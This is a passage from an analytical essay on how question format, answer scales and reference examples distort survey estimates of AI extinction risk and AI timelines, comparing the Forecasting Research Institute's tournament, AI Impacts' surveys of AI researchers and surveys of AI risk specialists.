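Format and examples therefore both affect estimates, and the format still matters when examples are supplied. The examples did not clearly improve the answers, as Persoskie and Downs found no evidence that estimates made with them agreed more closely with the same person's ratings on other scales. The "x in 100,000" format is not a percentage, but it shares the feature that probably matters here. People who stick to whole numbers cannot go below 1 in 100,000, just as people who stick to whole percentages cannot go below 1 in 100.

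Research on how large a stated chance feels supports titotal's view that format itself has an effect. Pighin and colleagues (2023) review experiments in which people treated a chance as higher when they read it as "1 in X". Tourists were less willing to visit a country where 1 in 3,811 people had tested positive for COVID-19 than one where 26 out of 100,000 had, which is nearly the same rate. More people wanted a lottery ticket with a 1 in 27 chance of winning than one with a 3.7% chance. If 1 in 1,000 feels bigger than 0.1%, a person who wants to convey that a risk is small will have to choose a larger X, which lowers the estimate. However, participants in these experiments reacted to numbers they were given rather than producing their own, so the results suggest the direction of the effect but not its size.

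In inflation surveys, changing only the range of numbers shown can change people's forecasts, even when the format stays the same. In *Measuring Inflation Expectations*, Becker, Duersch and Eife (2023) asked roughly 1,300 Americans to divide 100% of probability among ranges of possible inflation in the coming year. One group saw bounded ranges from −12% to 12%, with an open-ended range at each end. Other groups saw the whole scale shifted up or down. The average forecast was −0.32% on the lowest scale and 8.15% on the highest, at a time when actual inflation was 7.2%.

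The −0.32% is partly an artefact of the lowest scale, which put all inflation above zero into one open-ended range, so the researchers had to assume where in that range people's expectations lay. The probability that people gave to falling prices is a more reliable comparison. It averaged 36% on the lowest scale and 3% on the highest. Wider ranges also made people's answers more spread out, because people used about six of the ten ranges regardless of width. In a German survey of over 4,000 households, moving the scale up by four points again raised the forecasts.

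The people in these surveys seem to have treated the scale as a guide to what was plausible, and respondents in the extinction survey could have used the list of examples in the same way. But when the American respondents then gave a single figure for inflation, the scale they had seen made no significant difference. It had changed how they filled in the form without changing their view of inflation. They could draw on prices they had seen in shops and in the news. A person asked about extinction has nothing comparable to draw on, so a later question might not undo the influence of the examples.

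A dispute over health surveys also suggests that the visible range of a scale matters. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, describe an older scale that used ordinary percentages throughout but enlarged the part between 0% and 1%. This gave people room for small answers, but critics objected that it biased them towards low probabilities.

The examples probably account for more of the change of six orders of magnitude than the switch to "1 in X" does. In the inflation surveys, people's answers followed the range of numbers shown, although the notation never changed, and some respondents copied the bottom entry on the institute's shortened list. The evidence is far from conclusive, because Persoskie and Downs found a strong effect of format with and without comparisons, and nobody has measured the two effects on a question about extinction.

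### Whether experts would react in the same way

titotal raised the question under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, asking whether the high estimates for AI were merely an artefact of anchoring. An institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team but that it had probably influenced the tournament's participants less than the public. Most of the experts already had considered views on the subject, which left less room for the question to affect their answers. Superforecasters should be more fluent in probability than the average graduate, and so less likely to be caught out by a change from percentages to odds.

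titotal agreed that the effect would be smaller for experts, and smaller still for superforecasters, but replied that a much smaller effect could still be enormous. Being an AI expert does not make anyone immune to anchoring. If the change lowered the experts' estimates by four orders of magnitude and the superforecasters' by three, everything the employee had said would be true, but the risk estimates would still be very different. Dividing the experts' 3% by 10,000 gives 0.0003%, or about 1 in 330,000.

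| Reduction | Experts' median for AI by 2100 | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% (1 in 33) | 0.38% (1 in 263) |
| 10 times | 1 in 330 | 1 in 2,600 |
| 1,000 times | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 260,000 |
| 10,000 times | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 2.6 million |
| 600,000 times, as for the public | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 158 million |

titotal's example has a further consequence. With a 10,000-fold reduction for experts and a 1,000-fold reduction for superforecasters, the superforecasters' median would be 1 in 260,000, slightly higher than the experts' 1 in 330,000. In percentages, the experts' estimate is about eight times the superforecasters'. The best-known disagreement in the tournament would have vanished, and even reversed, without anyone having changed their mind about AI. These reductions are only illustrations, since no experiment has measured them. In September 2024 Karger told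 Rodriguez and Harris that the institute had not yet tried the method on superforecasters or experts.

The evidence on fluency with numbers is mixed. Bruine de Bruin and Carman randomly assigned 5,366 people in the Netherlands to type a percentage or to mark one on a line from 0% to 100%. Those who used the line gave fewer answers of exactly 0%, 50% or 100%. The difference was larger among people who were poor with numbers, which fits the employee's argument. In the American inflation survey, though, Becker and colleagues found little evidence that education, financial literacy or knowledge of the central bank's inflation target made people less sensitive to the scale. If skill with numbers protects people from these effects, it should protect AI researchers too, since their work is largely mathematical.

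After the tournament, Avital Morris and the institute set out plans to test whether even top forecasters could reliably distinguish 0.001% from 0.000001%. They noted that people usually treat a tiny probability as zero but give it too much weight when asked to think about it. A superforecaster's record comes mostly from questions on which distinctions this fine make no difference. For example, on a question about next year's election in a stable country, answering 1% when the right answer is 0.001% barely lowers a forecaster's score.

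Settled views seem to protect better, since a risk specialist who has long held an estimate of 3% can convert it to 1 in 33. About 42% of the tournament's experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism community, where people often discuss such probabilities. Many of the experts must have had a figure in mind before they signed up. titotal replied that people in the community may have such a figure, but everyone else won't.

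If the specialist first arrived at her 3% because someone asked her for a percentage, the format has already affected her estimate. She would give the same estimate if later asked for odds, but that would not show that it was free of bias.

The "1 in X" format is awkward for people who think catastrophe is likely. Whole numbers allow no answer between 1 in 2 and 1 in 1, so an expert whose estimate is 80% would have to write 1 in 1.25 or choose another number. Some of the drop in the public's estimates could never occur in a group with many high estimates, but the format might distort that group's answers in a different way.

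### The spread of answers in the tournament

The experts' individual answers provide an indirect test, since they show how experts used percentages when the risk seemed remote. titotal plotted these answers on a logarithmic scale. The AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10, with a median of 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. Asking for a percentage therefore did not confine them to numbers between 1 and 99.

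The estimates for 2100 were quite different from those for 2030. Two of the 29 AI experts gave estimates orders of magnitude below the rest. The others spread roughly evenly, on the logarithmic scale, from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty, with a median of 3%. The same people had been willing to write tiny percentages for 2030, so the simplest explanation is that they gave higher ones for 2100 because they thought the risk was higher. Many experts expect AI to become far more powerful over the century, which would explain the difference even if the format had no effect.

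The public also gave very small percentages for 2030. In the percentage survey, its median for extinction from AI by that year was 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000, which is lower than the experts' figure. Yet the public's median for 2100 fell by a factor of 600,000 when the institute switched to odds and gave examples. The experts' ability to express a tiny probability in percentages for 2030 therefore doesn't show that their answers for 2100 would stay about the same after that change.

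The public's figures are also hard to reconcile with the idea that percentages simply pull everyone above 1%. Perhaps people first decide whether an event is practically impossible or a real possibility, and only then look for a number to match. In percentages, they might give extinction by 2030 a string of zeros and extinction by 2100 a low whole number. After seeing a list of odds for events such as being struck by lightning or a newborn becoming president, they could express a "real possibility" as 1 in several million. An expert who thinks in the same loose categories would be vulnerable to this effect too, but one who built an estimate from separate judgments about AI would be less so.

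The spread of ten orders of magnitude in the estimates for 2030 could partly reflect such loose use of numbers. Two experts who both regard extinction by 2030 as negligible might write 0.01% and 0.0000001% without any factual disagreement. But the spread could equally come from real disagreement about how soon AI will become dangerous, and a single set of answers in one format cannot separate the two explanations. Superforecasters were no more uniform, despite their practice. The highest of their 88 estimates for 2100 was 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate.

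The median of the experts' 29 answers is the fifteenth from the bottom. Two answers for 2100 were already far below 1 in 1,000, so about 13 more would have to drop below that level for the median to do so. If the 42% who had attended effective altruism meetups is typical of the AI experts, about 17 of the 29 had not. Those 17 could bring the median down, but only if most of them had no settled view and reacted strongly to the new question. Meetup attendance is a crude sign of whether an expert had a settled view or would react strongly.

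The estimates of the tournament's AI experts, who had spent months on the subject and had written down their reasons, therefore seem unlikely to fall by four orders of magnitude. A fall of one order of magnitude is easier to believe and would still turn 3% into 1 in 330. The effect could be larger among AI researchers who answer general surveys, since fewer of them are likely to have a settled figure.

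## Randomised question wordings in surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field since 2016. For some questions, it randomly gives different respondents different wordings. When the groups are large, a clear difference between their answers can be attributed to the wording, since the groups otherwise differ only by chance. Changing the form of a question about dates moved the answers by decades, while changing the wording of a question about extinction moved the average by a few percentage points. Nobody seems to have asked AI experts for the same risk in both percentages and odds.

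### The four surveys

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey in detail. That survey went to people who had published in the previous year at one of six leading venues. The 2022 survey covered only two of these, the conferences NeurIPS and ICML.

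AI Impacts collected answers to the fourth survey in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, so even the newest figures predate the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article about the results, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses. It kept 1,580 after excluding those from people it had invited by mistake.

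To keep the 2023 survey short, AI Impacts gave most questions to only some of the participants, with larger groups for the questions it thought more important. Grace and her colleagues also varied the wording, citing Tversky and Kahneman's work on framing as their reason. They wanted to measure the effect of framing and to reduce it by combining the answers to different wordings.

Not every change of wording had an effect. One question asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and explained the term with a list of examples. One of its two versions included an extra example, about measuring and reducing biases in AI models. Among the 1,329 people who answered, the results for the two versions differed by only 0.03 standard deviations.

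### Asking for a probability or for a year

AI Impacts asks about the timing of future developments in two ways. Respondents estimate either how likely a development is by a given date (fixed-years questions) or when it will reach a given probability (fixed-probability questions). In 2023 they usually gave the probability within 10, 20 and 50 years, or the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Each respondent got the same kind of question throughout the survey.

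The choice of wording should make no difference to someone with a clear view. If a researcher thinks that a machine has a 50% chance of proving publishable theorems within 20 years, she should answer "50%" when asked how likely this is within 20 years, and "20 years" when asked how long it will take for the chance to reach 50%.

The most important of these questions concerned high-level machine intelligence, which AI Impacts defines as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were to consider only whether this was feasible, not whether anyone would actually replace the workers. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve of rising probability over time to each respondent's three answers, then averaged the curves. The average curve reached 50% after 17 years (about 2040) for respondents who got fixed-probability questions,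 and after 34 years (about 2057) for those who got fixed-years questions.

This is a framing effect in the strict sense, since both groups forecast the same event. The 17-year gap between the two kinds of question is also large compared with other differences in the data. Researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey, conducted in 2019, of people who had also answered in 2016. The combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, a shift of 14 years, which is slightly smaller than the gap between the two kinds of question.

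AI Impacts had also found in 2016 and 2022 that fixed-years questions produced later dates, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke. AI researchers work with probabilities far more than most people do, but this evidently did not make their answers consistent. The surveys included no laypeople for comparison, so they cannot show whether researchers are more consistent than the public.

Tversky and Kahneman's suggestion that people start near 50% and adjust too little does not explain why the 50% date moved back by 17 years. If AI researchers did this, their answers to fixed-years questions would be too high for early dates and too low for late ones. This would flatten the curve, but it would still cross 50% at about the same date.

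A better explanation may be that fixed-probability questions imply that the event will happen. Someone who doubts that machines will ever do every task can answer a fixed-years question with 5%, 10% and 20%. If she is asked for the year in which the probability reaches 90%, she still has to name one, and may choose a date that she would not otherwise have defended. The years in the fixed-years question could also act as anchors for the group that saw them, while the other group saw no years. A researcher who sees 10, 20 and 50 years may treat them as the range worth considering, as respondents in the inflation surveys seem to have done with the scale they were shown.

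The curve-fitting could also explain some of the difference. If a researcher gives a 40% probability for 50 years, the longest period on the form, her 50% date depends on how the fitted curve continues past that answer. Everyone in the other group gave a date for 50% directly.

Grace and colleagues do not know which kind of question gives more accurate answers, so they give both equal weight, which produces their headline forecast of a 50% chance by 2047. This average is a sensible compromise, but it will be accurate only if the errors from the two kinds of question cancel out, and they will not if both kinds lead researchers to give dates that are too late.

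Comparisons over time are more reliable than any single forecast date. If the organisers keep the wording the same, the same bias can make every estimate too early or too late without creating a false trend. The combined forecast in 2022 was 37 years, longer than even the 34 years that the fixed-years questions produced in 2023, so researchers did bring their forecasts forward over that year, whichever wording is best.

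The surveys have not tested this effect on existential risk itself, because every extinction question asked for a probability and none asked for the year by which the risk would reach, say, 10%. But the form of the question may still affect estimates of near-term risk by changing when researchers expect advanced AI. A researcher who thinks the danger begins with high-level machine intelligence will see more risk before 2050 if she expects that technology in 2040 than if she expects it in 2057.

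### Tasks and occupations

An even larger gap appears when AI Impacts asks about jobs instead of tasks. An occupation is fully automatable, in the survey's definition, once unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labour" is the point at which this holds for every occupation. Here too the question was about feasibility. In 2023, 1,714 respondents gave forecasts for high-level machine intelligence and 774 for full automation of labour:

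| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap | Years from the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 38 and 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 24 and 93 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 18 and 74 |

The figures for 2024 come from Portfolio. The gap in years has almost halved since 2022, but only because both expected dates moved closer to the present. In each survey, researchers expected full automation of labour to take about four times as long as high-level machine intelligence, so the smaller gap does not mean that they have become more consistent.

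Whether the gap is a framing effect depends on how the definitions are related. If an occupation is a collection of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation of labour should then come no later than high-level machine intelligence, and might come earlier, because some tasks belong to no occupation. Respondents instead put full automation decades later, so the difference between the definitions makes the gap harder to justify.

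Still, some of the gap might be legitimate. Grace and colleagues admit that the relationship between tasks and occupations is debatable. Taking responsibility for a patient or knowing which task to do next might seem to be parts of a surgeon's job beyond its separate tasks, but they sound like tasks themselves, and the definition of high-level machine intelligence covers every task.

The instructions also differed. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. If researchers expect a war or some other disaster to set science back, they would probably give later dates without that instruction.

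Disruption to science is unlikely to explain most of the gap. In the 2023 survey, the forecast for all tasks reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, so it was probably near 30% in 2037. The forecast for all occupations reached only 10% in 2037. For disruption to explain the whole difference between 30% and 10%, researchers would need to think it at least two-thirds likely that a disaster would hold back science within 14 years. It would be odd if so many of them believed this.

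Another difference is that the question about all occupations came at the end of a series. Respondents first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated. The most common type of answer, given by 91 respondents, was a computer or mathematical occupation. They gave a date for all occupations together only after answering these questions.

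Anyone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will find it easier to imagine a long delay. Listing arguments on one side had the same effect on students who estimated Helmut Kohl's election chances. But thinking of hard cases can also correct a mistake. The researchers who were asked about tasks may have forgotten how many tasks are hard to automate, which would make their date the biased one.

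Respondents could also have misunderstood the questions. After testing them, Grace and colleagues thought some people might include physical work when considering occupations but not when considering tasks. Others might have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite being instructed not to. These people would have answered a different question from the one asked. Even if they judged that question soundly, anyone who quoted their answers would be misled.

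The gap between tasks and occupations is weaker evidence of bias than the gap between fixed-years and fixed-probability questions, even though it is four times as large. At least three things changed at once, and the surveys do not separate them. Portfolio reports that those who ran the 2024 survey are still unsure why the gap exists.

The choice of which answers to report can also change the message. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* based its headline date on tasks alone, and described leaving out the later dates for occupations as biased. A later analysis, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combined the answers for tasks and occupations. It recommended saying that experts see a 20% chance that automation of all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. The usual headline for 2023 gives the impression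 that experts see even odds of machines outperforming people at everything by 2047, whereas the combined figures suggest that they consider this unlikely.

### Three questions about extinction

The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing effects among the weaknesses of expert surveys because alternative wordings give substantially different results. This is true of the questions about dates, but the answers about extinction differ much less.

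In 2023 AI Impacts gave each respondent one of three questions. The general wording asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A second wording asked for the probability that human inability to control future advanced AI systems would cause the same outcome. The third repeated the general wording but added "within the next 100 years". AI Impacts had already used the first two in 2022, with much smaller groups:

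| Wording | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| Loss of control, 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| General, 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Loss of control, 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| General, within 100 years, 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Extinction within a century is part of extinction at any time, so its probability should be the same or lower. The results for the 100-year limit fit this, with a mean 1.8 percentage points lower and the same median. With groups of this size, chance would produce a difference in means at least that large about one time in eleven.

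The small difference may mean that researchers think AI will cause a catastrophe this century or not at all. One reader in a LessWrong discussion of the survey, *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition*, thought it far-fetched that much of the risk lay more than a century away. But the respondents may also have paid little attention to the time limit. Someone who thinks of a risk as "low but real" and writes 5% may write 5% for any long period. Asking other groups about the next 10 and 30 years would help distinguish these explanations.

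The result for loss of control is harder to defend. The general question covers extinction caused by people's inability to control AI, as well as other possibilities, such as somebody deliberately using AI to design a deadly virus. Nobody with consistent beliefs can give the narrower question about control a higher probability, yet its median answer was twice as high.

### Rounding, chance and misreading

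Much of the difference between the medians comes from rounding. Few people would put the risk of extinction at 7%, so someone whose view lies between 5% and 10% will usually choose one of those two numbers. When answers cluster on a few round numbers, the median stays at one of them until slightly more than half the respondents are above it or below it, and then jumps to another.

The median for the loss-of-control question only narrowly reached 10%. Depending on the wording, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. The highest share must belong to the loss-of-control question, because the other two questions had medians of 5%. About 340 of its 661 respondents therefore answered 10% or more. If ten of them had answered below 10%, the median would have been below 10% too.

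The same thing seems to have happened to the general wording a year later. Portfolio reports a median of 10% for the 2024 survey, twice the 2023 figure, while the mean rose by about an eighth, from 16.2% to 18.3%. Anyone who saw only the medians would think that researchers had become twice as worried.

Rounding can also hide change. AI Impacts has asked how likely it is that technological progress will speed up dramatically within two years of high-level machine intelligence. The median answer was 20% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Opinion may have been stable, or it may have shifted by a few points without changing the median.

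But rounding does not explain why the loss-of-control question also had a higher mean. The difference in 2023 was 3.2 percentage points. Given the spread of the answers and the size of the groups, random assignment alone would produce a difference at least that large less than one time in a hundred. The difference in 2022 was 4.8 points, which chance would match or exceed about one time in twelve. Because the difference was in the same direction in both surveys, chance is an unlikely explanation.

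Some respondents may have misread the question, because "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" sounds like a fact rather than a possibility. A hurried reader could take the question to mean "If humans cannot control advanced AI, how likely is extinction?", and the answer to that could reasonably be much higher than the answer to the general question. A small share of such readers would be enough to produce the result. If one respondent in twenty misread the question and answered 80% instead of 16%, the mean would rise by 0.05 × 64 = 3.2 percentage points.

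Misreading is plausible because it probably happened elsewhere in the survey. When AI Impacts asked how much slower AI progress would have been with half as much funding, computing power or other input, far more people than expected answered exactly 0% or 100%. Grace and colleagues suspected that these respondents had misunderstood the question.

The other main possibility is a true framing effect. A question that names a specific way for AI to cause extinction may bring to mind a story that makes extinction seem more likely, even though the story excludes other ways it could happen. This effect cannot be separated from misreading using the AI Impacts data. The higher mean is only about 1.2 times the lower one, so the combined effect is tiny compared with the drop in the public's estimates between percentages and odds.

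For the 2024 survey, Portfolio gives a pooled mean of 18.2% for all three wordings, almost the same as for the general wording alone. The answers may still have differed by wording. If the loss-of-control question again produced higher answers and the 100-year question lower ones, these differences would roughly cancel out in the pooled mean.

### A fourth question, and how far the answers agree

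Respondents in 2023 also answered a broader question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence. They divided 100% probability among outcomes ranging from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5%, as in 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods concludes from the four questions that the median researcher sees at least a 5% chance of extinction or something similar, and that this finding is robust.

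The medians support that conclusion, at least for questions that ask for percentages, but the means support it less well. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome was 9% on the question about long-run effects, compared with 16.2% on the general extinction question. One would expect the first figure to be higher, because the long-run question also covered extremely bad outcomes other than extinction and told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, which should raise the risk for anyone who thinks it might never be built.

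Respondents' values could explain part of the discrepancy. On LessWrong, the same reader suggested that some respondents might regard severe disempowerment as good. They could then give it a high probability in the extinction question but not count it as an extremely bad outcome. Some AI researchers hold this view, but it would have to be common to lower the average by seven points.

The answer format is another possible cause. When people have to divide 100% among a list of outcomes, putting 60% on extinction leaves only 40% for the rest. This should mostly affect high answers, which influence the mean much more than the median. But the 2022 survey also included both questions, and the averages were much closer, at 14% and 15.7%. By 2023 one had fallen to 9% while the other had barely moved. A fixed effect of the format would have produced a similar gap in both years, so it cannot be the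 full explanation.

Agreement among the four questions would also be more impressive if four separate groups had answered them. Everyone who completed the survey answered the question about long-run effects and one of the three about extinction. Someone who has just written 5% for an extremely bad outcome may well write 5% again for a similar question, either to be consistent or because the number is fresh in her mind. Her first answer would then have anchored her second. All three extinction groups would have had much the same anchors, which could hide some of the effect of the different wordings.

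### Percentages in every version

All four questions also ask for percentages. If percentages lead people to give estimates above 1%, all four sets of answers would be too high and would still agree. The small differences among the wordings therefore provide no evidence about how researchers would answer in odds.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that the extinction questions in the 2023 survey took free-form numerical answers. Researchers could therefore answer as low as 0.001%, and they saw no list of options that could influence their idea of a normal answer. But the public could also write any number in the Forecasting Research Institute's first survey, and the public's estimates still fell sharply in the second.

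Grace and colleagues discuss the institute's experiment as a possible problem for their own results. They accept that a similar effect might apply to AI researchers to some degree, although expertise and quantitative training might reduce it. They also note that respondents who had thought more about the risks of AI tended to give higher numbers, so they think it unlikely that researchers would give radically lower numbers after seeing examples of other risks.

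This is only weak reassurance. Those who had thought more about the risks may have done so because they were already worried, so their higher estimates may not result from careful thought. A high percentage also does not show what odds the same person would give after seeing examples of rare events.

AI Impacts could test the effects of answer format and reference examples without a larger survey. In 2023 it gave the general wording to 1,321 researchers. It could have asked half of them for a "1 in X" answer and shown reference examples to half of each format group, which would have separated the two effects. Each of the four groups would have had about 330 people, more than enough to detect a tenfold change in the median.

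## Comparisons between surveys that asked in different ways

Without that experiment, the remaining evidence on how AI experts react to wording comes from separate surveys that asked in different ways. These comparisons are weaker than randomised ones because the people differ as well as the questions. Suppose some experts would put the existential risk from AI at 5% and the rest at 40%, however the question was worded. A survey in which 45% of respondents give the higher estimate would have a median of 5%, while one in which 55% do would have a median of 40%. The medians would differ by a factor of eight, even though the wording had no effect and the two samples were not very different.

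Surveys that asked in different ways usually also differ in their dates, invitations, definitions and organisers. They are still worth comparing, since nobody seems to have randomly assigned AI experts to different question formats to test some of the most important differences, such as whether respondents choose a probability from a list or write in their own.

### Two surveys of AI risk specialists

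Two surveys published in 2021 asked AI risk specialists how likely AI was to ruin humanity's future. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett ran the first in August 2020. Rob Bensinger ran the second in May 2021. He worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff tend to be very pessimistic about AI. Both surveys went to people at MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the funder Open Philanthropy, so many of the same people probably received both.

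| | Clarke, Carlier and Schuett | Bensinger |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 135 | About 117 |
| Answered | 75 (56%) | 44 (38%) |
| Response format | Menu of 33 percentages | Any number |
| Event | Existential catastrophe due to AI | A drastically less valuable future because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended |
| Median | 10% | 30% |
| Mean | 23% | 40% |

*Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, an Astral Codex Ten post about the first survey, points out that the survey's respondents had dedicated their careers to the dangers of AI, so it is unsurprising that they were more worried than AI researchers in general. The same is true of Bensinger's respondents, which makes the gap between the two surveys harder to explain.

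The broader question also produced the lower answers. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett counted any existential catastrophe that better development, use or governance of AI would have prevented, including one caused by deliberate misuse or by a war that AI had made worse. Bensinger's question covered only AI systems that fail to do what people intended. If the two groups had held the same views, the broader question should have produced higher answers.

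Clarke, Carlier and Schuett also asked how a catastrophe would happen if there were one. The median respondent gave a total of 50% to three scenarios in which AI systems with the wrong goals take control or gradually displace human influence. Half of 10% is 5%, so a figure nearer 5% may be the fairest to compare with Bensinger's 30%. This is only a rough guide, because multiplying medians does not give the median of the products, and some respondents may have had other failures of control in mind when they chose "other scenarios".

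### Why the two medians differed

The menu of answers is the most obvious possible cause of the difference. It offered fourteen options below 10%, starting at 0.0001%, but only two above 90%. Bensinger argued that so many fine gradations at the low end led respondents to think low answers were normal. The list also began with the lowest numbers, and on his screen he had to scroll down three pages to reach 65%, but he doubted that the order mattered much. His argument about the gradations fits the inflation surveys, in which people's answers followed the range of numbers on the form.

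Respondents also had reason to look to the answer options for guidance, since their median confidence in their estimates was only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. But the options could also have drawn some answers upwards. The middle option of the 33 was 20%, twice the median answer, so a respondent who took the middle of the list as typical would have answered higher than most people did. The mean of 23% also shows that a good number of people chose options far down the list.

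The definitions differed in a way that could have raised Bensinger's figures. He avoided the term "existential catastrophe" and asked whether the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". He meant roughly the same thing, but his wording could also cover a wonderful future that fell well short of an even better one. One respondent who answered 20% was unsure whether to count such futures, and would have given a lower number without them. Another answered 50%, but put the most plausible narrow reading at about 15%. A third answered 56%, but would have said 38% if the question's phrase about what the people deploying the systems intended was meant literally.

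People also disagree about how much loss is drastic. Bensinger would count the loss of a tenth of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, while the philosopher Toby Ord reserves the term for outcomes in which most of that potential is gone. Misreadings may also have lowered the answers to the earlier survey. One of its organisers suspected that some respondents took "existential catastrophe" to mean only extinction, even though the survey defined the term.

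MIRI's staff account for only part of the gap. Their mean answer to Bensinger was 80%, and they made up five of the 27 respondents who named an employer, compared with one of 43 in the earlier survey. Leaving out those five lowers the overall mean from 40% to about 35%. Among the 22 people who named a different employer, the median was still 26%. Bensinger also invited people at OpenAI and DeepMind, who were not invited to the earlier survey, but the median among OpenAI's respondents was also 26%, so including them did not raise the result.

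Many respondents would have known Bensinger's views. He ran the survey after an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he had criticised an analysis for giving too little weight to some of the risks. In that discussion he quoted his own prediction that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would put the probability of a similar outcome above 10%. He later acknowledged that people who had followed the discussion might have anchored on it or wanted to agree with him.

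Anchoring on 10% is unlikely to explain the high median, because it would pull an estimate of 30% down. A wish to agree with Bensinger could have pushed estimates up, especially as some respondents gave him their names. But any such pressure was too weak to produce the result he predicted. Of the 19 researchers from those organisations, 11 (58%) gave more than 10% on the question closest to his prediction.

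The people who responded may also have been more worried than those who did not. Fewer than 40% of those invited answered Bensinger's survey, and he noticed that respondents with high estimates were more likely to leave substantive comments. If worried people have more to say, they may also be more willing to fill in a survey. Chance could also explain some of the difference, because the samples were small and answers ranged from 2% to 96%.

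The definitions probably mattered more than the menu, because a few respondents said another reading would change their answers, in one case from 50% to 15%. The only evidence that the menu had an effect is an analogy with other surveys. A comparison with individually published estimates also suggests that something raised Bensinger's results, rather than that the menu lowered the others. A reader who kept a database of these estimates found Bensinger's results were about the fourth highest of fifteen, even though many of the estimates came from people at the same organisations and did not involve a menu. Bensinger thought optimists might be more willing to publish a number, which would make the published estimates the unrepresentative ones.

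### What worries researchers most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analyses 4,260 responses to a survey that researchers at University College London ran in June and July 2024. One open question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer, 3.4% named existential risk. More named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%).

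The 3.4% depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. They used 51 categories, assigned each answer to as many as three, and counted related concerns separately. Alignment and control (whether AI does what people want and stays under their control) accounted for 4.0% of answers, advanced AI for 2.0% and human disempowerment for 1.0%. Adding these to the 3.4% gives 10.4%, almost as much as the largest category, though the true total is probably lower because some answers must have fallen into more than one of the four categories. Combining other categories would also give larger shares; for example, nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned some kind of misuse or overuse.

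In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes sorting the answers by hand and acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped the categories. Karanam concludes that researchers are mostly not preoccupied with extinction, but adds that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", partly because a larger group was worried about alignment and control.

The small number of researchers who named existential risk is compatible with the median of at least 5% in the AI Impacts surveys. A researcher who puts the probability of extinction at 5% may name misinformation as their main worry, because they are certain that AI is already spreading it. If every researcher held these views, the median probability of extinction would be 5% and nobody would name extinction as their main worry. Conversely, someone who puts the probability at 0.1% might still name extinction,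 because nothing else would be as bad.

How much people worry about a danger depends on how severe, close and vivid it seems, as well as how probable it is. A parent may worry more about a child's exams than about a fatal car crash, while knowing that the crash would be far worse. The open question also allowed only one main worry, so the answers don't show how many researchers would have ranked extinction second.

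The 5% could be a polite way of saying "unlikely" rather than a considered belief. A 5% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, far more than anyone expects from misinformation, so if researchers believed in a risk of that size, more of them should have named it. This argument has some force, but it assumes that people worry in proportion to expected deaths, and hardly anyone does. The AI Impacts question also included severe disempowerment and, in most versions, had no time limit, so some of the 5% may refer to outcomes that are neither deadly nor near. AI Impacts notes that researchers often seem more concerned about problems other than extinction. It also doubts that 5% stands for a minuscule number, since a person who believed in 0.0001% and wanted to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%.

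The London survey also shows how much the form of a question can affect which worries people mention. The use of personal data without consent was among the researchers' top three harms when they chose from a list, but only 4.0% of them mentioned privacy when they had to name one worry in their own words. Much of the difference arises because they could choose several harms from the list, but a list also reminds people of dangers they would not have thought of unprompted, just as a question about the probability of extinction reminds them of extinction.

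### Do the questions presuppose a threat?

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking AI researchers for such probabilities at all. They argue that this treats researchers as having special knowledge of the future, reveals little about how uncertain or divided they are, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, made a similar complaint about the 2023 AI Impacts survey in the Scientific American article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He was one of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited to take part, but declined after reading the questions.

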